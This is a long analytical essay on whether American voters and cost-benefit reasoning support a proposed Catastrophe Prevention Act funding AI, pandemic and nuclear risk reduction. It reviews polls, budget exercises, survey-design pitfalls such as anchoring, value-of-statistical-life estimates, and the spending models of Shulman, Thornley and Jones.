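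They also tested campaign messages on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. Several members of the team work for the Seismic Foundation and want to mobilize the public over AI, so they probably weren't hoping for this result. Their surveys were done before the alarm of September 2026, and AI may have moved up the rankings since.

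Voters can support extinction prevention without making it a priority. Suppose 100 voters are considering hospitals, schools, job retraining and extinction prevention. Eighty call extinction prevention very important, but all 100 would fund the other three first. A pollster who asks only about extinction prevention will report 80% support, but extinction prevention will get nothing if the money runs out after three programs.

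In the Associated Press-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and roughly as many said the same about protecting the country's workforce. Most also rated limiting environmental harm and growing the economy as highly important. As with the ratings of legal protection, respondents could give all four goals the top rating without choosing which to cut first.

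Even when pollsters make people choose, the result depends on the alternatives. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 57% preferred a ban on new data centers in their community to data centers with no AI-specific regulation. When the alternative was data centers with safety rules for their AI systems, 38% preferred the identically worded ban. Support for the Act could shift just as much depending on whether voters compare it with doing nothing, with a smaller fund, or with spending the same $70 billion on Medicare.

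People may support spending on an issue even if it has low salience. A family may worry little about its fire insurance and still pay the premium every year, and voters could likewise rank extinction fifteenth among their concerns and accept spending 1% of the budget on it. Salience probably matters more for whether the Act would pass and survive. Trippenbach and colleagues note that when an issue gets little public attention, elites and institutions mostly decide the policy. The Act's sponsors might then get it through Congress without much public pressure, but a later Congress could also repeal it without much public notice.

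### Voters and AI experts on the same risks

Experts seem to be less worried about AI than the public is, although they know more about the danger and might be expected to want a larger budget. In *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024) put the same questions to 396 registered American voters and 118 AI researchers in October 2023. The researchers had all published at one of three leading machine learning conferences.

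Both groups considered 18 harms that AI might cause in the next decade or two, from discrimination and loss of privacy to terrorist attacks, the collapse of civilization and extinction. They rated each harm's likelihood from 0 to 100% and its impact from negligible to catastrophic. On the whole, voters rated both higher than the experts did.

Both the voters and the experts thought existential harms much less likely than economic or ethical ones, but worse if they happened. Voters thought existential harms more likely than the experts did, and they were especially worried about terrorists and other people misusing AI. They were also more likely than the experts to want to slow AI development.

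Either group could be wrong. Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest that experts may have incentives to play down risks they could be helping to create, while voters may exaggerate risks when the subject is frightening, as with terrorism. The expert sample is also weak because only about 1.5% of the roughly 8,000 researchers the team emailed completed the survey, despite the offer of a $50 gift card. Those who did may have been unusually worried or relaxed.

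Other surveys support the same conclusion, although their questions differ. Kestin and Soares cite a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers gave a median chance of 5% that AI would cause extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Elsey and Moss cite an earlier poll of Americans with a median of about 15% for extinction from AI by 2100. That is about three times what the 2018 participants gave for extinction from all causes over 100 years. Fear of AI has probably grown since 2018, but such a large difference also suggests that people don't have a stable estimate.

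A budget set by multiplying estimated likelihood by estimated harm would probably give more money to AI safety if it used voters' estimates rather than experts'. It is much less certain that voters would ask for more, because perceived risk and desired priority were only weakly related in the 2018 survey.

Majorities of both voters and experts wanted international treaties, intergovernmental organizations and nongovernmental organizations to manage most of the risk from advanced AI. Voters were warier of national governments than experts were. Since the Act would give its money to federal agencies, some people who share its goals might prefer that part of the money go to an international body.

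## Budget exercises in which people choose spending amounts

In most polls, people can ask for more spending on preventing disasters without saying how much or giving anything up. In a budget exercise, they have to choose amounts, and in some exercises they also see how their choices affect the deficit. No budget exercise appears to have included existential risk as a category, but researchers have asked people to set amounts for pandemics, asteroids and natural disasters. They have also let people cut or raise military spending, an obvious possible source of $70 billion a year.

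### A complete federal budget

The Program for Public Consultation, a research group at the University of Maryland, ran the most thorough exercise. Between 30 May and 16 June 2025, 1,214 American adults built their own federal budgets online. They could change spending on Medicaid, food stamps and the 32 main areas that Congress funds every year, and could raise or lower various taxes. They saw how each choice changed the deficit. They also read briefings and arguments for and against the proposals, which experts from both sides had checked for accuracy and balance.

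The Program for Public Consultation's *National Survey Finds Americans Favor a Federal Budget Completely Different* reports that a majority of participants cut the core defense budget by $60 billion and that Republicans cut it by $10 billion. Participants can't all have picked exactly these amounts, so the figures presumably mean that more than half cut at least that much. A $60 billion cut is about 7% of the $893 billion that Congress provided for defense in 2025, according to a table by the House Budget Committee Democrats. The program's later release, *National Survey*, adds that 71% of Republicans and 83% of Democrats did not raise defense spending, which Congress had just raised by $150 billion.

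Neither release mentions a category for catastrophe prevention. The closest areas are probably global health aid and research. Most participants cut neither, although the White House wanted to cut $8 billion from the National Institutes of Health and $5 billion from the National Science Foundation. Most participants did cut homeland security, by $1 billion according to the first release and $2 billion according to the second. The Department of Homeland Security includes FEMA, but the organizers had described homeland security as including border protection and immigration, so this cut may have little to do with disaster preparedness.

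The $60 billion from defense would cover most of the Catastrophe Prevention Act's minimum, but participants didn't move it to other programs. They kept most other spending about the same and reduced the deficit by $703 billion, more than 90% of it through higher taxes. They were therefore willing to raise roughly nine times the cost of the Act, though much of the money would come from other people. For instance, 78% adopted a $200 billion tax on fortunes above $50 million, which hardly any of them would pay.

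If the exercise had included a line for preventing engineered pandemics, some participants might have put part of this money there. Others might have given it nothing, because the screen showed the deficit and any new program would seem to make it worse. The sample is also imperfect, since participants came from opt-in online panels and the response rate was only 8.6%.

### What Americans would pay to prevent pandemics

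In January 2023, YouGov surveyed 2,000 American adults about pandemic preparedness for PAX sapiens, a foundation that works to prevent pandemics, and the Pandemic Action Network, a coalition that campaigns for preparedness. Their *National Poll on American Attitudes Toward U.S. Government Investments in Pandemic Preparedness* (2023) reports that Americans would voluntarily contribute as much as $83.5 billion a year. That is more than the Act's entire $70 billion, which covers pandemics and two other threats.

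The survey asked how much people would pay each year, if they could pay directly, for a "reliable and effective" national and global system to detect outbreaks and stop them from spreading. Respondents could enter any amount. The highest answer was $100 trillion, and the raw answers averaged about $100 billion. The analysts dropped 183 answers that exceeded the respondent's annual income or came from people who did not report their income. The remaining answers averaged $580, which the analysts multiplied by 144 million taxpayers to get $83.5 billion a year.

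The median answer was only $25, which gives a total of $3.6 billion. More than a third of the remaining respondents wrote zero.

A few very large answers account for the difference. The largest of the roughly 1,800 answers left after the cleaning was $240,000, which alone adds about $130 to the average and $19 billion to the national total. By the usual formula, the average has a margin of error of roughly $290 either way, so the total could be from about $42 billion to $125 billion.

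The average would be the right figure for a charity that could collect all the pledges. The median is more relevant to a legislator, because a flat charge above $25 would exceed what half of the respondents offered to pay. If the Act's minimum were divided evenly among 144 million taxpayers, each would pay $486, about 19 times the median.

This comparison may exaggerate the resistance to the Act. The Act also covers nuclear war and AI, which people might pay extra to address, and richer people would pay more than an equal share of the income tax. Some respondents may also have offered little because they expected others to pay nothing, and they could still vote for a tax that everyone has to pay.

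In the same survey, about 66% of respondents supported federal spending on preparedness when the question gave no amount. When a later question proposed spending an additional $88 billion over five years, about $17.5 billion a year, 50% supported it and 26% were neutral. Just before answering the later question, respondents read that COVID-19 had cost the federal government $14 trillion and that preparedness would cost less than half of one percent of that. The correct figure is about 0.6%, but a bigger problem is that almost any program looks cheap next to $14 trillion. Without that comparison, support might have been below 50%.

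The sponsors also say that 56% of Americans are willing to fund preparedness through the defense budget. These respondents agreed with a statement that preparedness matters for the country's security and economy, and that a "portion" of the defense budget could therefore properly go to it. The statement included a reason to agree but none to disagree, and it didn't specify whether the "portion" was $1 billion or $100 billion. Respondents who accepted only the first half of the statement had no way to say so. Still, the result is consistent with the Maryland exercise, in which people cut defense after reading arguments from both sides.

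### Asteroids

Asteroid impact is one of the few possible causes of extinction for which researchers have asked people to set a budget. Melamed, Rao and colleagues (2023), in *Popular Impact*, surveyed 2,997 people in the United States and the United Kingdom about planetary defense, which means finding and deflecting dangerous asteroids. By the end of the survey, respondents allocated an average of "3 percent more" to planetary defense.

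The team's conference slides don't give the starting amount, and "3 percent" could mean either 3 percent of that amount or 3 percentage points. If people began by giving planetary defense 10% of some budget, they ended at either 10.3%, a trivial change, or 13%, a fairly large one.

Melamed and colleagues conclude that people allocate more as they get more information. During the survey, respondents compared imaginary missions and read about possible side benefits and costs of investing in planetary defense. Reading about economic development and technology with security uses modestly increased support for higher investment. But answering a survey about asteroids could make asteroids seem more important, regardless of the information it contained. Separating the two effects would require a group that answered the budget question twice without reading anything useful in between.

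Respondents had clearer preferences about the missions. They wanted several countries to act together, launch early and use a spacecraft to knock the asteroid off course. They disliked using nuclear explosives or having one country act alone. Voters in the survey by Gruetzemacher and colleagues similarly favored international management of the risks from AI.

### Prevention or relief

In *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 about disasters, defined as damaging events related to weather or disease. After noting that more spending might require higher taxes, they asked whether people would put spending on prevention or relief first. Of those surveyed, 69% chose prevention and 20% chose relief. The researchers were testing a claim political scientists have often made, that voters reward politicians for helping after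 a disaster but not for preventing one. If true, a budget devoted entirely to prevention would have little chance.

They then tried to change people's minds with nine reasons to prioritize prevention and ten reasons to prioritize relief. On a scale from 0 to 1, average support for prioritizing prevention was 0.80 among people who had read only the reasons for it and 0.72 among those who had also read the other side. Support for prioritizing relief fell by a similar amount, from 0.61 to 0.55. The preference for prevention therefore held up after people read the opposing arguments. Ballot measures on disaster prevention have also passed about as often as other ballot measures, so voters seem to support prevention when real money is at stake.

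Gilens and colleagues describe two earlier studies in which people chose spending amounts. Bechtel and Mannino asked a national sample to divide $100 million between preparing for disasters and providing relief. The median respondent gave 48% to preparation, a much larger share than the US government gives it. Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor told people how much their state spent on each, the national average, and how much damage past disasters had done in the state. On average, respondents wanted about six times the current spending on both.

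The even split doesn't contradict the 69%. Someone can think prevention matters more and still give relief half the money, because people whose homes have flooded need help now. The sixfold increase applied to relief as well, so it isn't evidence of a preference for prevention. People might also want similar increases for many other state services if they saw how little each one costs.

Extinction would leave nobody to receive relief, so people who normally favor relief have no reason to reserve money for it, which should help the Act. But ordinary disasters are much easier to budget for, because voters can compare the cost of prevention with the damage it would prevent. More than 60% of Bechtel and Mannino's respondents were willing to spend between $2 million and $14 million on a dam that would prevent $20 million of flood damage. Economists attempt a similar comparison for extinction,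 but they have to use probabilities that nobody can check against past events, as they could for floods.

### Sliders that start at the current budget

Anchoring is also a problem when people choose amounts. A climate experiment on American parents shows that answers can be hard to interpret when everyone sees the same starting number.

Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*, tested whether letters written as if from 2050 would increase support for climate policy. The 1,654 parents in their final sample read about two possible futures, one with strong climate policies and one without. Some read a plain report, some AI-written letters from an imaginary person, and some similar letters presented as coming from their own child as an adult.

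The researchers then told participants that the climate policies would require higher income taxes and lower military spending. Participants set their preferred level of each on a slider from 0 to 100%. The researchers started the tax slider at 15%, which they said was the current average rate, and the military slider at 16%, which they said was the military's share of the federal budget.

The average answer for taxes was 19.9%, almost five points above the starting value. For the military it was 16.7%, slightly above the current share, although respondents had just been told that military spending would need to fall. Yet the same people apparently supported cuts to military spending, which they rated 5.2 on average on a scale from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support).

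Anchoring could explain part of this. People may start at the number they are shown and adjust too little, or treat it as a hint about a sensible answer. A slider strengthens the effect because leaving it where it starts takes no effort.

Another possible explanation is that participants could move the military slider down by at most 16 points but up by as many as 84. If nine people choose 10% and one chooses 77%, the average is 16.7%, even though nine out of ten want a substantial cut. The actual answers had a standard deviation of 17 points, so many people must have moved the slider a long way. The average can't show whether most of them wanted a cut, and the median would be much more useful.

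Because Powdthavee and colleagues used the same starting value for everyone, their results can't show how much it influenced the answers. A better test would tell everyone the true share but start the slider at 5% for half of them and 40% for the rest. Any difference between the groups larger than chance would then come from the starting position. Researchers could instead use an empty box, as in the pandemic survey, and accept a few extreme answers such as $100 trillion. Starting the slider at 1% would be a particularly bad choice for a survey on the Act, because an average close to 1% would look like support for the bill.

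The letters increased participants' empathy for people living in 2050 from 5.3 to between 5.8 and 5.9 on a seven-point scale, but didn't detectably change support for the climate policies, the preferred tax rate or the preferred military share. The experiment therefore offers supporters of the Act little evidence that people who care more about future generations will want to spend more on protecting them. However, support for the policies was already 5.8 out of 7 among people who read the plain report, so it had limited room to rise.

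### Why percentages mislead

The 16% in the climate experiment is the military's share of all federal spending. The House Democrats' table covers only discretionary spending, and defense is $893 billion of that $1,613 billion, or 55%. Someone who says the military should get a third of "the budget" is therefore asking to double its share of all spending, or to cut its share of discretionary spending by two-fifths. The 16% also depends on what counts as military spending, since $893 billion is only about 13% of a $7 trillion budget.

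The same problem affects the Act. One percent of all federal spending is about $70 billion, but 1% of discretionary spending is about $16 billion. If a poll doesn't define the budget, support for "1% of the budget" could mean support for either amount.

People also tend not to know how much the government currently spends on a program. In polls about foreign aid, the usual example, Americans have greatly overestimated its share of the federal budget and then preferred a share smaller than their guess but larger than the true one. RealClearPolling's *Polls Show Americans Favor Budget Cuts in Theory, Not in Practice* puts the true share at between 0.8% and 1.3%, depending on the year, and calls foreign aid the only specific item that people commonly want to cut.

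Suppose Daniel thinks foreign aid takes 20% of the budget and considers 8% about right. If a pollster asks whether aid should go up or down, he'll say down. If the pollster asks for his preferred share, he'll say 8%, which is at least six times what the government spends. Nobody could tell from either answer alone what he would want if he knew the facts.

Real polls on aid conflict in a similar way. AP-NORC's *Few want spending reductions on federal benefit programs* (June 2025) reported that the public wanted less spending on foreign aid. At about the same time, the Maryland participants left humanitarian and global health aid uncut and took only $1 billion from development assistance. The difference may be because they could see the spending levels, or because they had also read briefings and arguments.

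Most people probably know even less about current spending on existential risk than about foreign aid. Someone who believes the government already spends 5% of its budget on preventing extinction would think a 1% minimum pointless. Someone else might suggest 5% because it sounds modest, without realizing that it comes to $350 billion a year, about two-fifths of the defense budget.

Views on total spending are just as hard to reconcile with views on particular programs. In a February 2026 poll, YouGov (2026) found that 43% of Americans wanted to reduce federal spending and 28% wanted to increase it. Yet 74% wanted to spend more on veterans, 69% on Social Security, 67% on Medicare and 52% on the environment. In another poll that RealClearPolling describes, the average person wanted to cut federal spending by 40%. The think tank Third Way estimates that more than half of federal spending helps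 ordinary Americans afford expenses such as groceries, rent and health care, so a cut that large would almost certainly affect programs they want to expand. A majority could therefore support one more program, such as extinction prevention, in a poll without accepting the resulting total.

### What happens when people see the budget

YouGov's *Budget Experiment* (2025) tests how much this ignorance affects people's funding preferences. In May 2025, the company asked 1,149 adult citizens whether funding for each of 15 departments should go up, go down or stay the same. A randomly chosen half saw a chart of each department's budget in dollars before answering. The table gives the results for defense and five other departments.

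| Department | Increase, no chart | Increase, with chart | Decrease, no chart | Decrease, with chart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | 36% | 18% | 15% | 39% |
| Education | 47% | 57% | 16% | 18% |
| Veterans Affairs | 54% | 47% | 4% | 9% |
| Health and Human Services | 54% | 54% | 10% | 10% |
| Homeland Security | 36% | 38% | 13% | 12% |
| State | 25% | 24% | 12% | 13% |

The chart halved support for increasing defense spending and more than doubled support for cutting it. The effect was much smaller for the other departments, and differences of less than about seven points could easily be due to chance. Many people seem not to have realized how large the defense budget is compared with those of the other departments.

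However, the chart exaggerated the difference by showing $848 billion for defense and only $127 billion for Health and Human Services, which leaves out Medicare and Medicaid. Defense made up 54% of the spending on the chart but only about 12% of a $7 trillion federal budget. A chart that included Social Security, Medicare and interest on the debt would probably have persuaded fewer people to favor cuts. Anyone surveying the public about the Act would therefore have to choose comparison figures carefully, because a $70 billion program looks much larger beside the State Department's $59 billion than beside total federal spending.

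Even with this chart, only 39% wanted to cut defense. Another 35% wanted to keep it the same, and 30% of Republicans wanted to increase it. In the Maryland exercise, a majority favored a cut, but participants had also read arguments on both sides and could see the deficit.

Opinion also depends on the proposal. In July 2026, YouGov asked about raising the Department of Defense's budget from $891 billion to $1.14 trillion. Overall, 30% were in favor and 55% opposed, but 65% of Republicans favored the increase, compared with 11% of Democrats. A year earlier, most Republicans in the Maryland exercise had chosen a small cut. Republicans may have been more willing to support an increase they associated with a president of their own party. If so, a plan to pay for the Act out of the military budget could quickly become partisan, even though people in both parties made some cuts when they set the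 budget themselves.

### Do spending priorities follow death tolls?

People who don't know the size of the defense budget may not know the size of the dangers either. Better information should change voters' priorities if they want to save as many lives as possible but misjudge which risks kill the most people. It won't change them much if voters mainly care about other things, such as whether the victims deserve protection. Friedman's *Priorities for Preventive Action* tested these explanations with a survey of 3,000 Americans on 100 life-threatening risks, including cancer, bicycle accidents, climate change and nuclear war.

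The survey showed people two randomly chosen risks at a time. They might have to say which one killed more Americans last year, which was more unfair to the people it harmed, which the federal government had more responsibility for reducing, or which it should spend more money on. Each person made 60 comparisons. Friedman then scored every risk on each question by the share of its comparisons in which people chose it. Unlike ordinary priority polls, this method forces people to choose between risks. But it doesn't produce dollar amounts, and people could choose a risk in most of its comparisons even if it deserved only a small budget.

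Respondents judged the death tolls fairly well. They picked the deadlier risk in 72% of comparisons, and the correlation between perceived and actual deaths was 0.82. But their judgments of harm did little to explain their spending priorities. In Friedman's statistical model, a risk that won 50 percentage points more of its comparisons on harm than an otherwise similar risk would win only about 5 or 6 points more on spending. The same difference in unfairness would add about 20 points, and in government responsibility about 17.

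The gap between deaths and preferred spending was clearest for terrorism, which respondents ranked 51st for deaths, about level with tornadoes, but third for spending. They also ranked it second for both unfairness and government responsibility. They still gave deaths some weight, since cancer and heart disease took the top two places for spending.

Friedman also asked how the government should spend an extra $1 billion, because people might defend high spending on terrorism by saying that past spending has kept the death toll low. The two rankings were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.95, so respondents wanted additional money to go to the same risks.

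People didn't give extinction threats special priority for spending. Nuclear war ranked first for government responsibility but only 21st for spending, and war in general ranked 24th, below diabetes. Friedman sees no contradiction, since people can hold the government fully responsible for nuclear defense and still want a cheaper arsenal. His model also marked existential risks, which he defined as those that could do permanent, large-scale harm to humanity. Once he accounted for the other judgments, people showed no consistent preference for or against spending on them.

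He also asked which risks could do more harm in a particularly disastrous year. This is probably his best measure for the Act, because deaths last year are a poor guide to a catastrophe that has never happened. The answers had no clear effect on spending priorities in his main analysis, but they did in a more detailed one. Judgments of unfairness and responsibility mattered more in both analyses.

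Party differences were large for some risks. For example, Democrats ranked climate change sixth for spending, while Republicans ranked it 69th. In both parties, unfairness and responsibility predicted priorities better than harm did, so voters with very different rankings seem to use similar reasons.

The survey can't prove that these judgments cause people's priorities. Someone who already wants more money for counterterrorism might call terrorism especially unfair to justify the spending. The survey also didn't separately measure whether people thought spending would work. A voter could rank nuclear war 21st because she thinks another $10 billion would do nothing to prevent it, and evidence of an effective program might change her mind.

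If Friedman is right, though, telling voters how many people a catastrophe could kill may not be the best way to win support for the Act. In a follow-up survey, 500 people explained their judgments. They tended to call a risk unfair when someone inflicted it deliberately or victims had no control over it. They tended to hold the government responsible when many citizens were in danger, when people couldn't protect themselves without public help, and when protection didn't restrict civil liberties. Most of these conditions apply to a program to stop terrorists from releasing an engineered virus, as long as it relies on laboratory security and early detection rather than lockdowns. A program against supervolcanoes might attract less support, even if an eruption would kill as many people, because nobody would be to blame.

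## Cost-benefit estimates of how large the budget should be

The people in Friedman's survey mostly wanted to spend money on dangers that seemed unfair or that the government had a duty to prevent. Cost-benefit analysts ask how many deaths a program would prevent and how much people would pay for that protection. Federal agencies use this method for road safety and air pollution, and a few researchers have applied it to catastrophes that could kill most of humanity. Their budget estimates range from about $40 billion a year for a list of specific programs to several trillion for AI alone.

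### The value of a statistical life

Suppose 10,000 people would each pay up to $1,300 to reduce their chance of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay up to $13 million, and the reduction would save one of their lives on average. That $13 million is called the value of a statistical life. It measures what people would pay for small reductions in their risk of death, not the price of a particular person's life.

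Researchers can ask people what they would pay to reduce their risk of death, or infer it from their behavior, such as how much extra they earn for dangerous work. American agencies rely mainly on wage data, according to Shulman and Thornley, while European agencies tend to ask people directly. The U.S. Department of Transportation's main figure for the value of a statistical life in 2021 was $11.8 million, within a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million. A round $13 million allows for some inflation since then.

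The most a country should pay for a safety program is its population, times the value of a statistical life, times the reduction in each person's chance of death. Imagine a program that lowers every American's chance of dying in a catastrophe over the next ten years by 0.001, or one in a thousand:

340 million × $13 million × 0.001 = $4.42 trillion

The most the government should spend is $442 billion a year for ten years, in return for saving 340,000 American lives on average. If it could get the same reduction in risk for $50 billion a year, it should spend only that. The ceiling also depends on how much the program would lower the chance of death, which nobody can measure. If the reduction were only one in 100,000, the ceiling would fall to $4.4 billion a year.

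The Catastrophe Prevention Act would cost $70 billion a year, or $700 billion over ten years, which is about $2,060 per American. By the same formula, it would have to save about 54,000 American lives on average to be worth that much, which means lowering each American's chance of death over the decade by about 1 in 6,300.

These sums are much larger than the amounts people offer in surveys. The program in the example is worth $1,300 a year to each American, but the median respondent in the 2023 pandemic survey offered $25. The two figures don't necessarily conflict, because the survey didn't specify how much safer the money would make anyone. Still, someone who would gain from the Act, judging by her job choices, could easily vote against it.

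The formula also omits most of what distinguishes extinction from other catastrophes. It gives the same result whether a catastrophe kills every American and nobody else or kills all of humanity, and it assigns no value to people who would have been born later. The formula also becomes unreliable for large risks. At $13 million per statistical life, removing a 10% chance of death would be worth $1.3 million to each person, which is more than most people could pay.

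### Federal and military spending

The *June 2026 Fiscal Update* (2026) from Congress's Joint Economic Committee reports military spending of $868 billion in fiscal year 2025 and $900 billion in the twelve months to June 2026, or 12.5% of all federal spending. It also cites Congressional Budget Office projections that total spending will be $7.449 trillion in fiscal 2026 and $7.772 trillion in 2027. The U.S. Treasury's *Monthly Treasury Statement* (2026) shows national defense spending of $804 billion in the first ten months of fiscal 2026, or 12.8% of spending. Its national defense category includes nuclear weapons work at the Department of Energy.

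The $442 billion ceiling is about 6% of federal spending and 49% of military spending. The Act's $70 billion is about 8% of military spending.

Military spending may soon rise considerably. President Trump requested $1.5 trillion for fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026. UA.News' *US Senate subcommittee proposes $1.1 trillion for defense in 2027* reports that this included $1.15 trillion in the base budget and $350 billion through reconciliation. In June, House appropriators released a bill of about $1 trillion, according to Insinna's (2026) *House appropriators release $1 trillion defense bill for FY27*. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends $1.073 trillion, or 3.22% of GDP by the committee's estimate.

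By early December 2026, Congress had not enacted any of these full-year amounts. The two chambers hadn't agreed on a total, and the $350 billion package appeared to have no way forward, according to Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request ‘Cannot Be Cut’*. The government was running on temporary funding due to expire on 11 December.

This uncertainty would matter if drafters tied the Act's minimum to the military budget. A minimum of 8% would be $72 billion based on the past year's spending but $120 billion based on the president's request.

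The Act's sponsors could also borrow an argument from the defense bills. The Senate bill would move nearly $69 billion that the administration wanted as one-time money into regular funding to make it "stable, sustainable, and predictable", according to the Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Defense, 2027*. Vaccine laboratories and AI safety teams need steady funding too. However, the senators chose yearly appropriations rather than a legal minimum.

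### Shulman and Thornley's calculation

Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, a much higher threshold than a tenth of humanity. They take their main probabilities for the next 100 years from the philosopher Toby Ord, who estimates a 10% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI, a 3% chance of one from engineered pandemics, and a 5% chance of a full-scale nuclear war.

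If these risks are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 83%. That leaves a 17% chance of at least one. If the risk is the same in every decade, it is about 1.85% for the next ten years. Since a catastrophe of this size would kill at least five of every nine people, each American has about a 1% chance of dying in one this decade. That is roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

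The estimate could be too low because Ord's 3% excludes engineered pandemics that kill billions but from which humanity recovers. It could also be too high, because Shulman and Thornley assume that a full-scale nuclear war would kill 5 billion people, although scientists disagree about how badly the smoke would damage harvests. Shulman and Thornley also acknowledge that AI and engineered pathogens may be more dangerous in later decades than in this one.

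They then add up the ten-year cost of a set of programs:

| Program | Ten-year cost |
|---|---|
| President Biden's 2023 biodefense proposal, extended from five years to ten | $176.4 billion |
| A national network to look for new pathogens in water and wastewater | $122.4 billion |
| A larger budget for the Biological Weapons Convention | $0.8 billion |
| Measures against nuclear war | Up to $10 billion |
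| AI safety and governance | Up to $10 billion |
| Total | $319.6 billion |

To be cautious, they assume the programs would cost $400 billion over the decade, or $40 billion a year. They also assume that the programs together would reduce the chance of a global catastrophe this decade by 0.1 percentage points, which would save at least 181,500 of 330 million Americans on average. At $7 million per statistical life, the lowest figure in the Department of Transportation's range, saving those lives is worth $1.27 trillion.

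They also discount the benefits by 7% a year, because cost-benefit analysts give less weight to benefits that arrive later. They assume that the government pays the whole cost at the start and the risk falls only after ten years. This cuts the benefit roughly in half, to $646 billion, but the programs still pass the cost-benefit test. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans alive today, so the benefit to them alone is about $517 billion.

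Most of these choices make the programs look worse than they probably are. With an $11.8 million value per life, a 3% discount rate and a reduction of 0.5 percentage points, which they consider a better estimate, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

The weakest step in the estimate is the assumption that the programs would reduce the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking readers to imagine a huge number of possible worlds that fit present evidence. They think it plausible that the programs would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in every thousand of these worlds. This would remove about a twentieth of the total risk, but they have no trial or historical record to support the figure. Under their other cautious assumptions, the programs would fail the cost-benefit test if they reduced the risk by less than about 0.06 percentage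 points.

The programs could also pass a cost-benefit test as a group even if most of the money achieved little. AI accounts for more than half of the estimated risk but only about 3% of the cost. If $10 billion of AI research provided nine-tenths of the benefit, the other $310 billion would buy about $65 billion worth of safety, and Congress would do better to fund only the AI research.

Shulman and Thornley make a separate argument for the pandemic programs, which make up most of the cost. One estimate puts the total cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion. Pandemics that bad have happened about once a century, so the risk is around 1% a year. Reducing it to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the programs cost, so they would have to prevent almost one in five such pandemics to break even. The calculation still involves guesswork, but it is based on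 a kind of disaster that has happened and doesn't require an estimate of the probability of extinction.

Even if Congress accepted the whole calculation, it would have a reason to spend about $40 billion a year on these programs, less than the Act's minimum, but would still need a separate reason to fix the amount by law.

### Why they leave out future generations

Longtermists argue that extinction would be an overwhelming moral loss because so many future people would never live. Shulman and Thornley argue that acting fully on this view would burden people alive now too heavily. A government that did so could pay researchers large salaries to stop working on technologies with even a very small chance of causing extinction. It could also build underground colonies whose residents stay cut off from the world and train to rebuild civilization. It would fund this by raising taxes and cutting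 programs with little effect on existential risk, such as Social Security, much medical care and parks.

They call such a policy "democratically unacceptable", meaning that a democratic government couldn't adopt and maintain it because it would lose the support of most citizens. They see moral objections to imposing it and think the attempt would probably fail anyway. Cost-benefit analysis avoids the problem because it starts from what citizens would pay for their own safety, so the policies it recommends rarely cost them much more than the benefits are worth to them.

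Shulman and Thornley also think that longtermists would lose little by accepting this limit. Many of the best ways to prevent extinction also save people alive today, so an ordinary cost-benefit test would already justify funding them. Once those are funded, further programs reduce the risk by less. In their example, an engineered pathogen has a 10% chance of infecting more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe if it does, for a total risk of 1%. Safer research would halve the first chance, and early detection would halve the second. Either one alone would reduce the total risk by 0.5 percentage points, but whichever is adopted second would reduce it by only another 0.25.

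The example shows why returns can diminish, but not how quickly they do in reality. A longtermist could reply that even a very small further reduction in risk matters if the future may contain trillions of people. Shulman and Thornley's answer is partly about fairness, since they think longtermists have moral reasons to respect their fellow citizens' preferences.

They count future generations in the budget only through what people today would pay to protect them. People sometimes pay to uphold their moral commitments, for example by supporting wheelchair access that they will never use. If Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 a year to protect humanity's long-term future, the government could justify spending $1.65 billion a year on refuges where survivors could rebuild. This might be a sensible way to set a budget based on the sympathy for future people that Martínez and Winter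 found, because it requires asking people how much they would pay.

The two writers want to put this cost-benefit rule into executive orders, regulations and law. It is quite different from a spending floor. If only $30 billion worth of programs passed the test one year, spending under the rule would stop there, while the Act would require another $40 billion on programs that failed.

### Jones's model of spending on AI risk

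The economist Charles Jones imagines a typical person who divides income between consumption and reducing the risk that AI will cause extinction. Consuming less now improves the person's chance of being alive later. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, he writes this choice as maximizing

u(c) + (1 − δ(x))βV

Here c is consumption and u(c) is the satisfaction it provides. The person spends x on safety, which lowers the extinction risk δ. V is the value of the rest of the person's life, and β discounts it because it comes later. At the best budget, another dollar of safety is worth as much as the consumption it replaces.

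His main example has these assumptions:

- AI has a one-time 1% chance of causing extinction, ten years from now.
- Spending can remove at most half of that risk.
- One full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part.
- A life is worth $10 million, about 180 times yearly consumption per person.
- Only people alive today count.

Under these assumptions, the best budget is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which would reduce the extinction risk from 1% to 0.67%. At a GDP of $30 trillion, that is $4.7 trillion a year, more than five times military spending. Jones then adds a future generation as large as today's population. He values each of their lives at twice the remaining life of an average American today, because they would have their whole lives ahead of them. This triples what is at stake and raises the best budget to 29.5% of GDP.

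The table shows how his result changes when he varies one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Best share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| Main example | 15.8% |
| Extinction risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Extinction risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Spending can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| One year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

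Because nobody knows the right assumptions, Jones also runs 10 million simulations that vary them. The best budget averages 8.1% of GDP if only people alive today count and 18.4% if one future generation counts too. It is zero in 33% of simulations in the first case and 15% in the second, usually because the risk is very low or spending does little to reduce it.

These percentages are hard to reconcile with the value of life that Jones uses. One year's GDP is about $85,000 per person. In his main example, spending that much would lower the extinction risk by 0.25 percentage points, which at $10 million per life is worth $25,000 to each person. The spending would therefore fail a cost-benefit test, yet the optimal spending in his model is more than one and a half years' GDP over the decade.

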